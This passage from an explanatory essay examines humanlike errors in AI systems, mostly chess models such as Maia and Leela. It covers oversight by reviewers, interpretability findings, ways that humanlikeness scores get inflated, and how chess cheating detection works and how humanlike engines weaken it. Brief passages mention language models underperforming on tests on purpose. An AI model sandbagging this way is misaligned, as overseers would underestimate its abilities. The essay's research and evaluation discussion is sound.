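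Each of nine judges gave higher grades to models more similar to itself. The correlation averaged 0.84, though much of that reflects accuracy, because good judges resemble good models. Correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

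These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that proving the cause would require making a model less similar without making it less capable. They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. If this continues, models will become worse checks on one another just as their errors become harder for people to find. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how similar the errors of today's strongest systems are.

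Differences between models also help in training. In the same paper, training strong models on labels from weaker ones raised the strong models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. The gains were largest on tasks where the two models' errors overlapped least. The strong models also correctly answered 42% of the items that the weak model got right but a copy of the strong model trained on the true answers got wrong.

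Shared judgements also cause harm when many organisations use similar models. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants randomly and independently, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Every firm was advertising the same job, so some of those applicants may have been rejected because they were a poor fit, not because the models made a mistake. But when one model underrates an applicant, other models often do too.

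### Checking everything or only the hard cases

The two arguments conflict because they favor different kinds of error. Nobody expects an agent to fail on cases that people find easy, but those errors are simple to catch. Errors on cases that people find hard are easy to expect but difficult to catch. Which kind is worse depends on how many cases the reviewer looks at.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 cases are hard for people and 800 are easy. A reviewer would get 40% of the hard cases and 2.5% of the easy ones wrong, or 100 in all. Three systems also make 100 errors each. The first is humanlike and has the reviewer's error rates on hard and easy cases. The second errs at random on 10% of all cases. The third makes all its errors among 200 easy cases of one recognisable kind, such as handwritten forms. Within each kind of case, each system's errors are independent of the reviewer's.

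| System | Errors left if the reviewer checks every case | Errors left if the reviewer checks 200 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike errors | about 33 | 52, checking the hard cases |
| Random errors | 10 | 88, checking the hard cases |
| Errors on one recognisable kind of easy case | about 3 | about 3, checking that kind |

When the reviewer checks everything, the humanlike system leaves three times as many errors as the random one. When the reviewer has time for only 200 cases and picks the hard ones, the humanlike system leaves fewer. So the argument from independent checking is stronger under full review, but weaker than the argument from predictability when people choose what to check by their own sense of difficulty.

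The last system does best either way, and its errors are the least humanlike of the three. Its advantage under partial review depends on users knowing where it fails. Vafa and colleagues suggest interfaces that show people where a model performs well, which could provide some of this knowledge. That might be easier than changing the errors, but only if the failures follow a pattern someone can find and describe.

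### Isn't it better to avoid the error?

When a system makes fewer errors, people have fewer to predict or catch. A reviewer can't miss more errors than the system makes. If the system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, at most 1% of cases go wrong, even if the reviewer would make all the same errors. If a system and a reviewer each erred independently in 10% of cases, both would also err in 1% of cases. So adding humanlike errors to an accurate system can't be justified as a way to get more correct answers.

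Developers can rarely eliminate errors altogether, so they choose between systems of similar accuracy or decide which remaining errors to work on first. If people review all of an agent's output, developers should start with the errors that people also make, since reviewers will catch many of the others. They should start with failures on easy cases if users check only what looks hard.

The objection also depends on the aim being a correct answer. In some uses the aim is a faithful simulation, so avoiding an error that a person would make is a fault. A simulated pupil who never makes a mistake can't show whether tutoring software explains mistakes well, and an opponent that never blunders gives a beginner no practice in punishing blunders. Monroe and colleagues list capturing natural mistakes and supporting teaching among the uses of Maia-3.

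Teaching software needs both a simulated pupil that makes the mistakes real pupils make and a tutor that predicts those mistakes and still knows the right answer. Hamade and colleagues' chess partners divide the work similarly. They use Maia to predict a weak player's moves, and two of the three agents use Leela, which is much stronger, to respond to them.

### Whose errors should a system resemble?

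A simulation should match the errors of people at the skill levels it represents. A practice opponent for a 1200-rated player might imitate players rated 1200 or slightly above, and a simulated class should include weak and strong pupils in realistic proportions.

The choice is less obvious for a system whose work people review. A specialist who reviews a system that errs like a specialist will miss many of its errors. Errors typical of trainees are easier for the specialist to catch, and they are easy to expect because experienced doctors have usually supervised trainees. A system that errs like someone less expert than its reviewer can therefore satisfy both arguments, as long as it doesn't make more errors than a specialist-like system would. The most worrying case is a trainee reviewing a system with specialist-like errors, because the trainee may neither expect nor recognise them.

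Nobody appears to have tested this with professionals at several levels of expertise. In such a test, trainees and specialists would diagnose the same cases, as in the kind of study described earlier, and then each group would review a system's answers.

The chess experiments give some guidance for systems that must adapt to a partner of unknown skill. Hamade and colleagues built versions of all three agents for an 1100-rated junior and for a 1900-rated one, then swapped the juniors. When paired with the weaker junior, the agents built for the stronger one still beat Leela's team in both games, scoring 51% to 57%. Of the six agents built for the weaker junior, three scored below 50% when paired with the stronger one, and the lowest scored 37.5%.

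The researchers think that agents built for the weaker junior took more risks to set traps, which failed against better players. This evidence suggests that overestimating a partner's skill is safer than underestimating it. That may not be true in teaching, where there is no opponent to trap and a pupil can be left understanding nothing if an explanation is too advanced.

### Systems better than any expert

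Once a system makes fewer errors than the best people, no level of human expertise matches its accuracy. Kappa also becomes uninformative. It is always 0 between a perfect system and a fallible person, and, as Klein and colleagues point out, it is undefined between two perfect agents.

Expert review can also add errors when the system is more accurate than the expert. Suppose the system is wrong in 1% of cases and the expert in 10%, independently, and each case has two possible answers. They disagree in 10.8% of cases, with the system right in 9.9% of all cases and the expert right in 0.9%. An expert who always overruled the system would introduce 11 errors for every one they corrected, raising the error rate from 1% to their own 10%.

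A human reviewer can still help if they can tell which answer is right after seeing both. Mathematicians, for example, can often follow a proof they couldn't have found. But when a judgement can't be checked this way, as with a forecast about events decades away, independent errors aren't enough to make an expert's disagreement useful.

The argument from predictability still partly holds. People will keep deciding when to use these systems, so surprising failures on easy tasks will matter even if they are rare. Models of humanlike error also remain useful for understanding the people an agent works with. Leela plays far better than its weak partners, but agents that could predict those partners' mistakes made better teammates. A superhuman medical system might similarly need to predict which of its instructions a tired nurse or a worried patient would misread.

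### Imitating particular people

A model can serve a person better when it reproduces their errors more closely. Hamade and colleagues built models of two Lichess players, rated 1650 and 1950, to use as juniors. An expector scored 57% and 53% with these juniors when it relied on the general 1900 Maia model, and 68% and 66.5% when it relied on a model of the particular player. General models were still of some use. With models of 23 other players as juniors, an expector that used the Maia model nearest each player's rating had a median score of 53.3%.

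The same personal model can also play in that person's place. Cheating detectors may compare a suspicious game with the player's past games, and a bot tuned to those games is designed to look normal in that comparison. An impostor could also use such a bot to play convincingly under someone else's name. Researchers have identified players from their moves with high accuracy, so someone could use a model made for coaching to link a person to an account they meant to keep anonymous.

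These risks grow as models need less data to imitate someone. Tang and colleagues' method adapts to a new player from about 20 games. Many people have published that many without expecting anyone to build a model of them. In chess, the harm is mostly limited to cheating and lost privacy. A model that imitated a particular doctor's decisions, including the mistakes, could do more damage. Someone could use it to predict when that doctor would miss a problem, or present its output as the doctor's own opinion.

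Developers can avoid deceiving players by labelling bots, and they lose little by doing so because a practice partner remains useful when its opponent knows it is a program. Labelling doesn't address consent or privacy, but developers can also ask permission before modelling an individual and let that person delete the model. For most practice games, a model of players at a given level of expertise is good enough and avoids the consent and privacy problems altogether.

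## What humanlike errors show about an agent's workings and aims

The arguments so far depend only on which errors an agent makes. A more ambitious claim is that humanlike errors are evidence of alignment in the strong sense, meaning that the agent's aims agree with people's. The argument has three steps:

1. The agent errs as people do, so it works as people do.
2. It works as people do, so it will also behave as they do in new situations.
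3. It will therefore value what people value.

### Why shared errors are informative

Two students who both answer a question correctly may have nothing in common except knowing the answer. If they give the same wrong answers, the match needs another explanation. When two students both miss ten four-option questions and pick among the wrong options at random, the chance that they pick the same one every time is about 1 in 59,000, so a teacher who saw ten matches would suspect copying.

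Errors can also distinguish between theories that predict the same correct answers. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 58 − 23 right, as does a child who borrows properly, but only the faulty rule gives 45 for 81 − 46. As Keramati and colleagues note, teachers and designers of tutoring software have studied errors for decades to learn how students reason. *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures* argues for also using errors to compare people with AI, but warns that coarse statistics such as error consistency can hide the details that identify a strategy.

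A shared error shows only that the two agents had something in common, which may just be the question they were answering. If 80% of the people who get each question wrong choose the same tempting option, two unrelated people who get the same ten questions wrong will choose the same wrong answers on all ten about 1.6% of the time.

Shared training data is another possible cause. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 language models and found that every pair chose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. The least similar pair was about 3 standard deviations above chance, and the median pair about 13. Developers train language models on much of the same text, which could explain both this pattern and the similar one that Kim and colleagues found, even if the models work differently.

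### The same errors from different workings

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold any one-hour typed conversation without thinking. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour, so a large team could in principle list every one in which one side replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's imagined Aunt Bertha would. After each remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way and types its next line. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", yet it would reproduce any arithmetic slips Aunt Bertha would make.

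Block's other example is Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Every mistake Jones makes is a grandmaster's mistake, even though he only copies their moves.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine's fault lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Even if that is right, a test that only compares answers would miss the fault.

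Nobody could build Block's lookup table, and a chess model that predicts moves in new games can't work like one, because few positions recur after the opening. Block's argument shows that the first step isn't logically valid, but the realistic alternatives to human workings are other ways of computing an answer.

A match with human errors is evidence of shared workings only if an agent that worked differently would probably not have matched. But training on human decisions pushes any sufficiently flexible system towards human mistakes, however it works inside. Maia's match with people is therefore weaker evidence about how people think than an equally close match from a system that had never learned from human choices.

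Monroe and colleagues show how much an agent's play depends on its training target. They used one network design, Chessformer, for both Maia-3 and a network inside the engine Leela. Maia-3 learned to predict people's moves, while the Leela network learned to predict which moves an earlier Leela favoured after searching ahead in games against itself. The new network made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger, and versions of Leela with Chessformer networks beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

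The humanlike player and the superhuman engine differ in size and training data but represent the board in the same basic way, so knowing an agent's design reveals little about its errors. We can also infer little about an agent's design from how humanlike its errors are, since Allie and the small Maia-3 have very different designs but predict human moves about equally well.

### Inside chess networks

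Two networks with the same design can compute different things after training. Athreya and Malladi state that the agreement they measured between vision models and people "does not imply human-like internal mechanisms". Researchers have to examine the network itself to learn about its mechanisms.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied why Maia-2 blunders when its rating input is low. They collected more than a million positions in which it blunders at the lowest setting but plays the best move at higher ones. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact about the board from the network's internal activity. The probes covered 172 chess concepts, including threats to particular pieces. Their accuracy averaged about 96% and hardly changed with the rating input. The network's activity generally still contained information about a threat when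 the model chose a move that did not address the threat.

The researchers next retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's internal activity into moves and holds 8.2% of its parameters. On new positions, this raised the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activity at the highest rating setting.

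This is good evidence that Maia-2 can make a novice's move even when it has information the novice might lack, but the evidence has limits. The researchers chose positions that the model could already solve at a high setting, and they trained a separate final layer for each concept. They also used only concepts that depend on the current board, so the results don't cover plans several moves long. Nobody has examined what the novices notice, either. Some may overlook a threat while others notice it and misjudge it, and we can't tell which from their moves alone.

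*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* offers some evidence for a more human way of working. Its author disabled the 128 attention heads in the medium-sized Maia-3 one at a time, at ratings from 700 to 2500. Attention heads pass information between squares. For forks, in which one piece attacks two others, the heads that mattered most were deeper in the network at higher ratings, by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer in an eight-layer network.

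The paper likens this to an earlier finding that people plan further ahead as they gain expertise. The comparison is loose, because one more layer of a network is not the same as looking one more move ahead. Puzzles with a checkmate in three moves produced no larger shift than those with a checkmate in one, and even blunders and quiet moves shifted to deeper layers.

Studies of Leela show that a network can also make an error after finding the solution. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move a Leela network would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output was a different move. The network still represented later moves of the solution, and these representations affected its output. In 97% of the puzzles, it evaluated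 its position as better after the correct move than after the move it chose.

The later layers shifted towards safer play, but 87% of the missed solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers altered the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in another Leela network. It gave a checkmate in one move a probability of only 28.8%, apparently because it put too much weight on defending around one pawn.

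A cautious player might consider a winning sacrifice and reject it, while a beginner might never think of it. If both play the same safe move as Leela, an error profile records the same mistake for all three.

### From familiar items to new situations

An agent that worked exactly as people do would also behave as they do in new situations. But researchers have evidence only about the situations they tested. If an agent matches people on all of 1,000 randomly chosen items, researchers can be 95% confident that it differs from people on fewer than about 0.3% of items of that kind. The calculation doesn't apply to other kinds of items.

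Suppose a novice loses pieces because they never check the opponent's reply, and a network has learned in which familiar positions novices lose a piece. The two may make errors in the same positions in ordinary games. If the pieces start on different squares, the novice still won't check replies, but the patterns the network learned may no longer apply.

Chess960 is a chess variant that shuffles the starting pieces on the back row. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays standard chess at grandmaster level but drops closer to amateur level at Chess960. They trained probes on standard positions to detect six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre. The probes were 1 to 12 percentage points less accurate on Chess960 positions, depending on the idea and the type of probe.

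The researchers conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The fall in playing strength supports this better than the probes do, because probes trained only on Chess960 positions often did even worse. Those positions may be harder to classify, or 240 may be too few to train a probe. The network also learned from an engine's evaluations, so its failure is an example of narrow competence rather than of how a humanlike player fails.

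In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (November 2026) directly compared how machines and people classify unusual pictures. They tested four image classifiers trained to give the same answer when a picture is slightly altered. Earlier research had found that this training makes networks resemble biological vision in some ways. The researchers took two classifiers at a time and adjusted an image generator's inputs until the classifiers confidently disagreed, with one favouring "lion", for instance, and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels for the 1,008 pictures, with ten people judging each one.

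Each classifier agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to target it, about the same as guessing. The classifiers did no better on pictures that all ten viewers agreed on. The majority choice of the other viewers predicted a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

The two classifiers' average had to be 50%, because they always favour opposite labels and so exactly one of them agrees with each person. The informative finding is that none of the four stood out. By comparison, in a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier scored about 86%.

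The other classifiers give a fairer estimate of the general gap. Seventeen robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures agreed with individual viewers 67.3% of the time, while viewers agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

The experiment shows that classifiers can handle familiar pictures well and still draw the boundaries between categories in different places from people. The four classifiers were right on 71% to 80% of a standard set of pictures with 1,000 categories. The experiment doesn't show how often classifiers and people would differ in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for pictures that cause disagreement. The researchers also hadn't first checked that the classifiers made humanlike errors on ordinary photographs.

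Humanlike behaviour may not carry over even between ordinary tasks. Athreya and Malladi ranked models on four tests of how they group shapes, colours and objects. The correlations between the rankings were only 0.15 to 0.62, so a model that resembled people on one test often did not on another.

### Mistakes about means and choices of ends

An agent that made human mistakes in every situation could still have any aim. Suppose a program plays chess exactly as a typical 1500-rated person does. One owner uses it to give children practice, and another enters it in online prize tournaments under false names. It makes the same good and bad moves for both. An agent that plans as well as an average person might likewise underestimate delays whether it is organising a charity dinner or a fraud.

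Researchers also have to assume an aim before they can call anything an error. Giving away the queen isn't a mistake for a player who wants to lose. Block recounts an older argument that behaviour depends on beliefs and desires together, so someone who doesn't take an ice cream cone may not want one, or may not realise what it is. It is usually safe to assume that people on a rated chess site want to win. But when an agent's aims are in doubt, assuming that it wants to win takes for granted what researchers are using the test to find out.

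An agent can also do badly on purpose. Jiao and colleagues cite research in which language models underperformed on tests because of their instructions or training. They don't suggest that Maia-2 conceals anything, or that language models work the same way. Still, a tester who saw only Maia-2's low-rated play would greatly underestimate the ability that retraining one layer can bring out. Novice-like errors are therefore weak evidence that an agent lacks the ability to do harm.

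Human behaviour is an unreliable standard for good aims because people lie, take bribes, favour their friends and cheat at chess. Records of their decisions reflect this, so a model that perfectly matched a company's past hiring decisions would reproduce any prejudice in them. Imitating a more expert group doesn't solve the problem, because a chess player rated 2500 can still be dishonest.

### What can still be inferred

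Despite these objections, if an agent matches people's errors on items that were not in its training data, users can expect similar errors on more items of the same kind. A hospital could use this expectation to decide which scans need a second look, but it would have to test the system again if it bought a different scanner or began treating a different group of patients.

If an agent's errors match people's even though it never learned from human answers, researchers have a reason to look inside it for a strategy that people also use. They need other evidence to determine an agent's aims, such as what its training rewarded and what it does when pursuing its goal would harm the people it works for.

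## How a humanlikeness score can be inflated, and what prevents it

A humanlikeness score can rise without any change in the agent because the test is easy or its data are faulty. It can also rise because developers tuned the agent to the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it their target.

### Moves that anyone can predict

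Some moves can be predicted without any knowledge of people. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, whose cheating-detection method FIDE uses, takes 20% as the share of positions with a forced or otherwise obvious best move (*Prof. Regan's statistical system*, 2025). If a model predicts all of those moves and its overall accuracy is 57%, it predicts only 46% of the rest.

Counting obvious moves also makes differences between skill levels look smaller. According to Regan, players rated 1400 choose Stockfish's top move about 39% of the time and players rated 2800 about 61%, or about one and a half times as often. Without the obvious moves, the figures are roughly 24% and 51%, so the stronger players choose the top move more than twice as often.

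The effect can be larger in a single game. During the 2006 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik's opponents complained that over 80% of his moves in one game matched those of a leading engine. ChessBase reports that Regan confirmed the figure but found that many of those moves were forced, and that the match rate was quite normal without them.

Memorised openings can also inflate a score, because a model can predict repeated moves by storing a player's habits. In one of *Matilda*'s data sets, 35% of the test moves from the first ten half-moves repeated a move that the same player had made in the same position in the training games. After the twentieth half-move, the share was 0.7%. Excluding the repeated moves made little difference in this case. For players rated above 3000, *Matilda* reports a 21.9% improvement in log loss over Maia-3 on all test moves and 20.9% without the repeated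 ones.

To prevent this, researchers should report hard positions and errors separately. They should decide which positions are hard before looking at the test players' moves, for instance by measuring how often other players err in them. They can then compare the agent's mistakes in those positions with people's. Selecting only the positions where the test players erred would distort log loss, for the reason given earlier.

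Comparing the score with a simple baseline also helps. Anderson and colleagues' figures put Maia about 10 points ahead of Leela, which was not built to imitate people. That lead is more informative than Maia's accuracy of 53%.

### Positions that the filters remove

Many chess tests drop the opening and all positions in which a player is short of time. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* measures the effect by testing two large models on games from May 2026, first with Maia-3's filters and then without them:

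| Test positions | Number | Maia-3 | Clock-aware model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz, filtered | 515,927 | 57.46% | 57.88% |
| Blitz, unfiltered | 721,907 | 57.04% | 57.60% |
| All speeds, unfiltered | 1,485,359 | 55.45% | 56.79% |

The filters remove 29% of the blitz positions but raise Maia-3's accuracy by only 0.42 points. The drop in the last row is larger, partly because Maia-3 was trained only on blitz games and the set in that row includes faster and slower games.

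The clock-aware model leads by 4.9 points in the most hurried positions, which is more than its lead in the overall scores. The altered-clock experiment showed that a model without clock information also blunders too rarely in these positions. Researchers should therefore test on unfiltered play and report errors by remaining time.

Researchers should also publish the exact list of test positions, because a written description may not match the positions actually used. Siu and Istead found that the released Maia test set covers a wider range of ratings than the original paper describes and includes some positions where the player had little time left.

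### Games the model may have seen

The Maia and Maia-2 benchmarks use games from December 2019, and Allie's uses games from 2022. Lichess publishes its games, so a newer model may have trained on the test games unless its developers removed them. The safest remedy is to test on games played after training ended.

The May 2026 games meet this condition for Maia-3. It scored 57.46% on them with its usual filters, slightly above its 57.1% on the 2022 games. This gives no sign that memory inflated the older score, although the two sets contain different positions.

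Splitting the data by date doesn't remove every overlap. When two players in a data set play each other, one player's moves from that game may be in the training data and the other's in the test data. *Matilda* checked this by excluding all test moves that came from games used in training. Its improvement for players above 3000 went from 21.9% to 24.0%. Only 3,510 moves by 43 players remained, so the check rules out a large effect but not a small one.

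Language models may likewise have been trained on exam questions, and even on the published share of pupils who answered each one correctly. One check is to ask a model for those shares directly. Acquaye and colleagues' models did very badly at this, so memorizing the published shares probably doesn't explain why their simulated classes did well.

### Machines in the human data

Test data can also contain moves that no person chose. Lichess lets engines play under accounts with a BOT title, and it flags accounts that it has caught cheating. *Matilda* looked up the status of every account in its data and found that machines and flagged players dominate the highest ratings:

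| Rating | Share of raw data from engine or flagged accounts |
|---|---|
| 1000–2500 | almost none |
| 2800–2900 | 12–42% |
| 2900–3000 | 59–77% |
| Above 3000 | 76–98% |

The ranges reflect differences between samples of games. Of the 532 accounts in the raw data above 3000, only 154 belonged to verified humans.

A model can therefore score well at the highest skill levels by imitating engines. Suppose engines made 80% of the moves in a test set. A model that predicts 70% of engine moves and 50% of human moves scores 66%. Another that predicts 55% of engine moves and 60% of human moves scores 56%, although it predicts human moves better.

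Matilda was especially exposed to this problem because it uses Stockfish's scores to adjust its predictions, which would help it predict other engines' moves. Its developer removed 2,892 accounts from both the training and test data. Those accounts had supplied 21.5% of the raw data. The paper doesn't report how much Matilda's scores would have risen with them included.

Even a careful audit misses cheaters whom the site hasn't caught. Catching them takes time, so the newest games, which are the least likely to have been in the agent's training data, may also contain the most undetected cheating. Researchers can check the accounts again some months later and recalculate the scores.

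### Measures that reward the wrong behaviour

Top-choice play raises move-matching accuracy by leaving out the mistakes that only a minority of players make. The average probability that a model gives to the person's move has the same weakness. In the position where people split 55%, 30% and 15%, a perfect model assigns those same probabilities and averages 41.5%. A model that assigns 90%, 7% and 3% averages 52.1%, even though its probabilities are badly wrong.

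A developer can also choose whichever measure favours a model. Johnson's *Nova*, a forum post from April 2026, compares the chess engine Nova with Maia-3. Maia-3 had the higher accuracy (54.8% against 54.6%), but Nova gave the human move a higher average probability (42.5% against 42.1%). The gaps are tiny, but a developer could present either model as the leader.

When a measure pools many positions, an agent can raise its humanlikeness score by spreading out its moves. This may explain part of the improvement from search in the study of 16 champions.

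Log loss penalises overconfidence and excessive spread, but it changes little when a model underestimates how often people make rare mistakes. If 2% of players blunder in each position and a model predicts 1%, its log loss rises by only 0.004. *Matilda* gives Maia-3's average log loss as 1.139, so halving the predicted blunder rate would change the score by about a third of one percent. Researchers should therefore report log loss together with curves of error rate and error size from sampled play. The curves show whether blunders are missing, while log loss measures how well the model's probabilities match the moves people play.

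### Choosing the result afterwards

A study that tests many skill levels and reports the best one is likely to find a match somewhere. Suppose an agent is just different enough from people that it should fail an equivalence test, and has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If researchers test it separately in nine rating bins, it has a 37% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.95⁹).

Developers also inflate the score when they try several groups of judges, or keep adding judgements until the agent passes. Researchers should choose the strata, judges, sample size and equivalence margin before collecting data, and report every result. As with classifiers, they should also check that the judges can detect a weakened engine.

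Regan warns of a similar temptation in cheating investigations, where people who suspect a player may pick out a run of moves that happens to match an engine. His screening program avoids this by following a fixed procedure that normally covers every move from turn 9 to turn 60.

### Mistakes added to reach a target

A score based on the overall error rate is the easiest to inflate. A developer can make a strong engine play bad moves at random, just often enough to match the human blunder rate. Matching that rate also raises the largest kappa the engine can reach.

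To expose this trick, researchers can check where the mistakes fall. Suppose 2% of players err in each of the easier half of positions and 18% in each of the harder half, for an average of 10%. An engine that errs at random also errs 10% of the time, but far too often in easy positions and too rarely in hard ones. On average, 10% of players err in the positions where this engine errs. For an agent that makes mistakes where people do, the figure is 16.4%:

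(0.5 × 0.02² + 0.5 × 0.18²) / 0.10 = 0.164

Researchers should also check which wrong move the agent chooses. If most people who err in a position take the same poisoned pawn, an agent that picks among 20 bad moves at random will rarely take it.

A legitimate design choice can make a measure useless as evidence, as happened with Nova. Nova learned from 500 million positions in human games, and a filter removes some of its weaker moves to set the playing level. Johnson tuned the levels so that Nova-1500 makes one- to two-pawn mistakes about as often as 1500-rated blitz players on Chess.com. This is sensible for a practice opponent, but because Johnson set the rate, the match can't show whether Nova's mistakes are humanlike in other ways. They may be, since they come from a model of human play.

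A capable system might also underperform on purpose, so a humanlike score does not put a limit on its ability.

### How chess cheating detection works

Chess cheating detection is the longest-running case of people trying to beat a measure applied to them. A cheater secretly plays an engine's moves, and detectors flag play that is too good for the player's rating. TIME traces Regan's work on the problem to the 2006 accusations against Kramnik. When FIDE adopted its current rules in November 2024, Regan's method was the only statistical one it had approved.

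Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, describes a model that predicts how often a player of a given rating should choose each move. It starts with an engine's evaluation of every legal move. If a move is worse than the best one by δ, and the best one has probability p₁, the move's probability is:

p = p₁^E, where E = e^((δ/s)^c)

The numbers s and c describe the player. A lower s, called sensitivity, means that the player notices smaller differences between moves. A higher c, called consistency, means that the player makes fewer large mistakes. For the best move, δ is 0 and E is 1. If two other moves have E values of 1.5 and 3, then p₁ must satisfy:

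p₁ + p₁^1.5 + p₁³ = 1

The solution is about 0.51, so the three moves have probabilities of 51%, 36% and 13%.

The basic model has no information about the pieces or the board, so it gives two equally bad moves the same probability even if one is a much more natural mistake. Regan later added information about how each move's evaluation changes as the engine searches deeper, because a trap often looks good at first. With this addition, the model predicts that an inferior move is the most likely choice in about 15% of positions.

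### Intrinsic ratings

The same model can estimate a player's strength from the quality of their moves instead of their game results. Regan finds the values of s and c that best fit the player's moves and converts them to what he calls an intrinsic performance rating.

At a 1979 tournament in Montreal, Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal tied for first place after 18 games each. Karpov's official rating was 2705 and Tal's was 2615, but their intrinsic ratings were 2625 and 2730. The margins of error were 155 and 185 points, so the intrinsic ratings don't show that Tal played better.

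An intrinsic rating of 1500 would mean that an agent's moves are about as good overall as those of 1500-rated players, but not that it makes the same mistakes. An engine that blunders at random could be tuned to reach that rating.

### Working out a z-score

To test for cheating, Regan compares the player's matches with the number the model predicts. If r is the predicted chance of a match on each move:

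z = (actual matches − Σ r) / √(Σ r(1 − r))

According to Regan, a player rated about 2100 should match Stockfish on about 50 moves in 100, with a standard deviation of 5. A player who matches on 62 has a z-score of (62 − 50)/5, or 2.4. At the same rate over 400 moves, the player matches on 248. The expected number is 200 and the standard deviation is 10, so the z-score rises to (248 − 200)/10, or 4.8. Regan's full method uses a somewhat larger standard deviation, because a player's choices on neighbouring moves are not independent.

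FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) combine the results of three such tests, covering agreement with the engine's top move, choices among equally good moves, and the size of errors. Without other evidence, a combined score above 4.25 creates a presumption of cheating in online games, while the threshold for games played in person is 5.00. When other evidence exists, FIDE can use a score of 2.50 or more to support it.

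The thresholds differ mainly because cheating is much more common online. By chance, about one honest player in 30,000 would get a z-score above 4. Regan estimates that about one online player in 50 cheats, so 30,000 online players would include 600 cheaters and about one honest player with such a score. If only one in-person player in 5,000 cheats, 30,000 in-person players would include six cheaters. Even if all six scored above 4, about one in seven of the players with such a score would be innocent.

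The prediction also has to account for the positions in the game. Regan told The Spectrum, a student newspaper, about a game in which Hans Niemann, a grandmaster facing cheating accusations, matched the engine on 71% of moves. That was about 10 percentage points more than a player of Magnus Carlsen's class usually matches. But the game had many obvious moves, and the model predicted a 69% match.

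### What totals miss

The z-score adds up matches, so it doesn't reflect which positions the player got right. A player who finds only the hard moves can get the same score as one who finds only the easy ones. Log loss and the person-fit statistics described earlier would both detect the difference.

*Chess Signatures of Play* (Turk and Polson, 2026) proposes a test that also uses the order of moves. It measures whether a player's accuracy tends to rise just after positions become difficult, which is unusual for people. After each new game, the test multiplies a running total by a number that reflects how surprising the game is compared with the player's honest past games. For an honest player, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however often investigators check it. Repeating an ordinary test after every game would raise the chance of a false accusation.

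In simulations, the test flagged none of 400 honest players and 98% of those who relied heavily on an engine, usually within 14 games. It caught 46% of those who used moderate help. However, Turk and Polson built the simulated cheaters to show the pattern the test detects, so its accuracy on real games is unknown.

### When engines imitate people

Weakened engines used to be easy to recognise. Regan reports that in 2012 the former world champion Garry Kasparov correctly distinguished five games played by masters rated around 2200 from five played by engines weakened to the same level. If he knew there were five of each, his chance of sorting all ten correctly by guessing was 1 in 252.

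An engine that imitates people removes much of the evidence that detectors rely on. None of these studies tests a detector against such engines, but Regan's figures give a rough idea of the effect. They imply that a player rated 1500 should match Stockfish about 41% of the time. If the player copied Stockfish on every move, the z-score would pass 5 in under 20 moves. If the player instead copied an engine that faithfully imitates players rated 2100, the match rate would be about 50%, and the z-score would take about 700 moves to reach 5.

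Help that wins more games has to raise the quality of play, which a detector can still measure. But the statistics alone can't distinguish a machine imitating a 2100-rated player from a person who plays at that level but has a low rating, such as a child who has improved quickly. Investigators would need other evidence, such as the player's past games, supervised games or the timing of moves.

Timing evidence may also weaken. In the most hurried positions, people averaged 1.2 seconds per move. The clock-aware model in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* predicted 1.3 seconds, while a model without clock information predicted 3.1.

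Once researchers publish a detector, developers can train an agent to pass it, which makes passing a less reliable sign that the agent's errors are humanlike (Goodhart's law). An independent group should therefore keep some test positions and at least one measure private until the agent is final.

### A reporting standard for "errs like a 1500-rated player"

A dispute over cheating claims shows why published definitions matter. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) concerned Kramnik's social media posts about alleged cheating in online chess. FIDE's management complained that some of his metrics, such as "average amount of blunders", were undefined or ambiguous. Regan and another expert said such public allegations require disclosure of the data and methods. Kramnik replied that his statistics were reliable and that he was willing to submit them for independent review. FIDE's ethics commission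 found him responsible for multiple violations of FIDE's codes over his public statements.

A study that claims a chess model errs like a 1500-rated player should publish:

1. **The exact claim.** It should name the rating pool, time control and stratum, such as Lichess blitz players rated 1500 to 1599, and state whether the model uses sampled play.
2. **The test positions.** They should come from unfiltered games played after training ended. The study should list them, along with the accounts it removed and why.
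3. **The definitions.** These include the blunder threshold, the engine version and search depth, and the rule for deciding which positions are hard.
4. **The plan.** The study should fix its measures, sample sizes and margins before testing, and disclose which measures the developers used for tuning.
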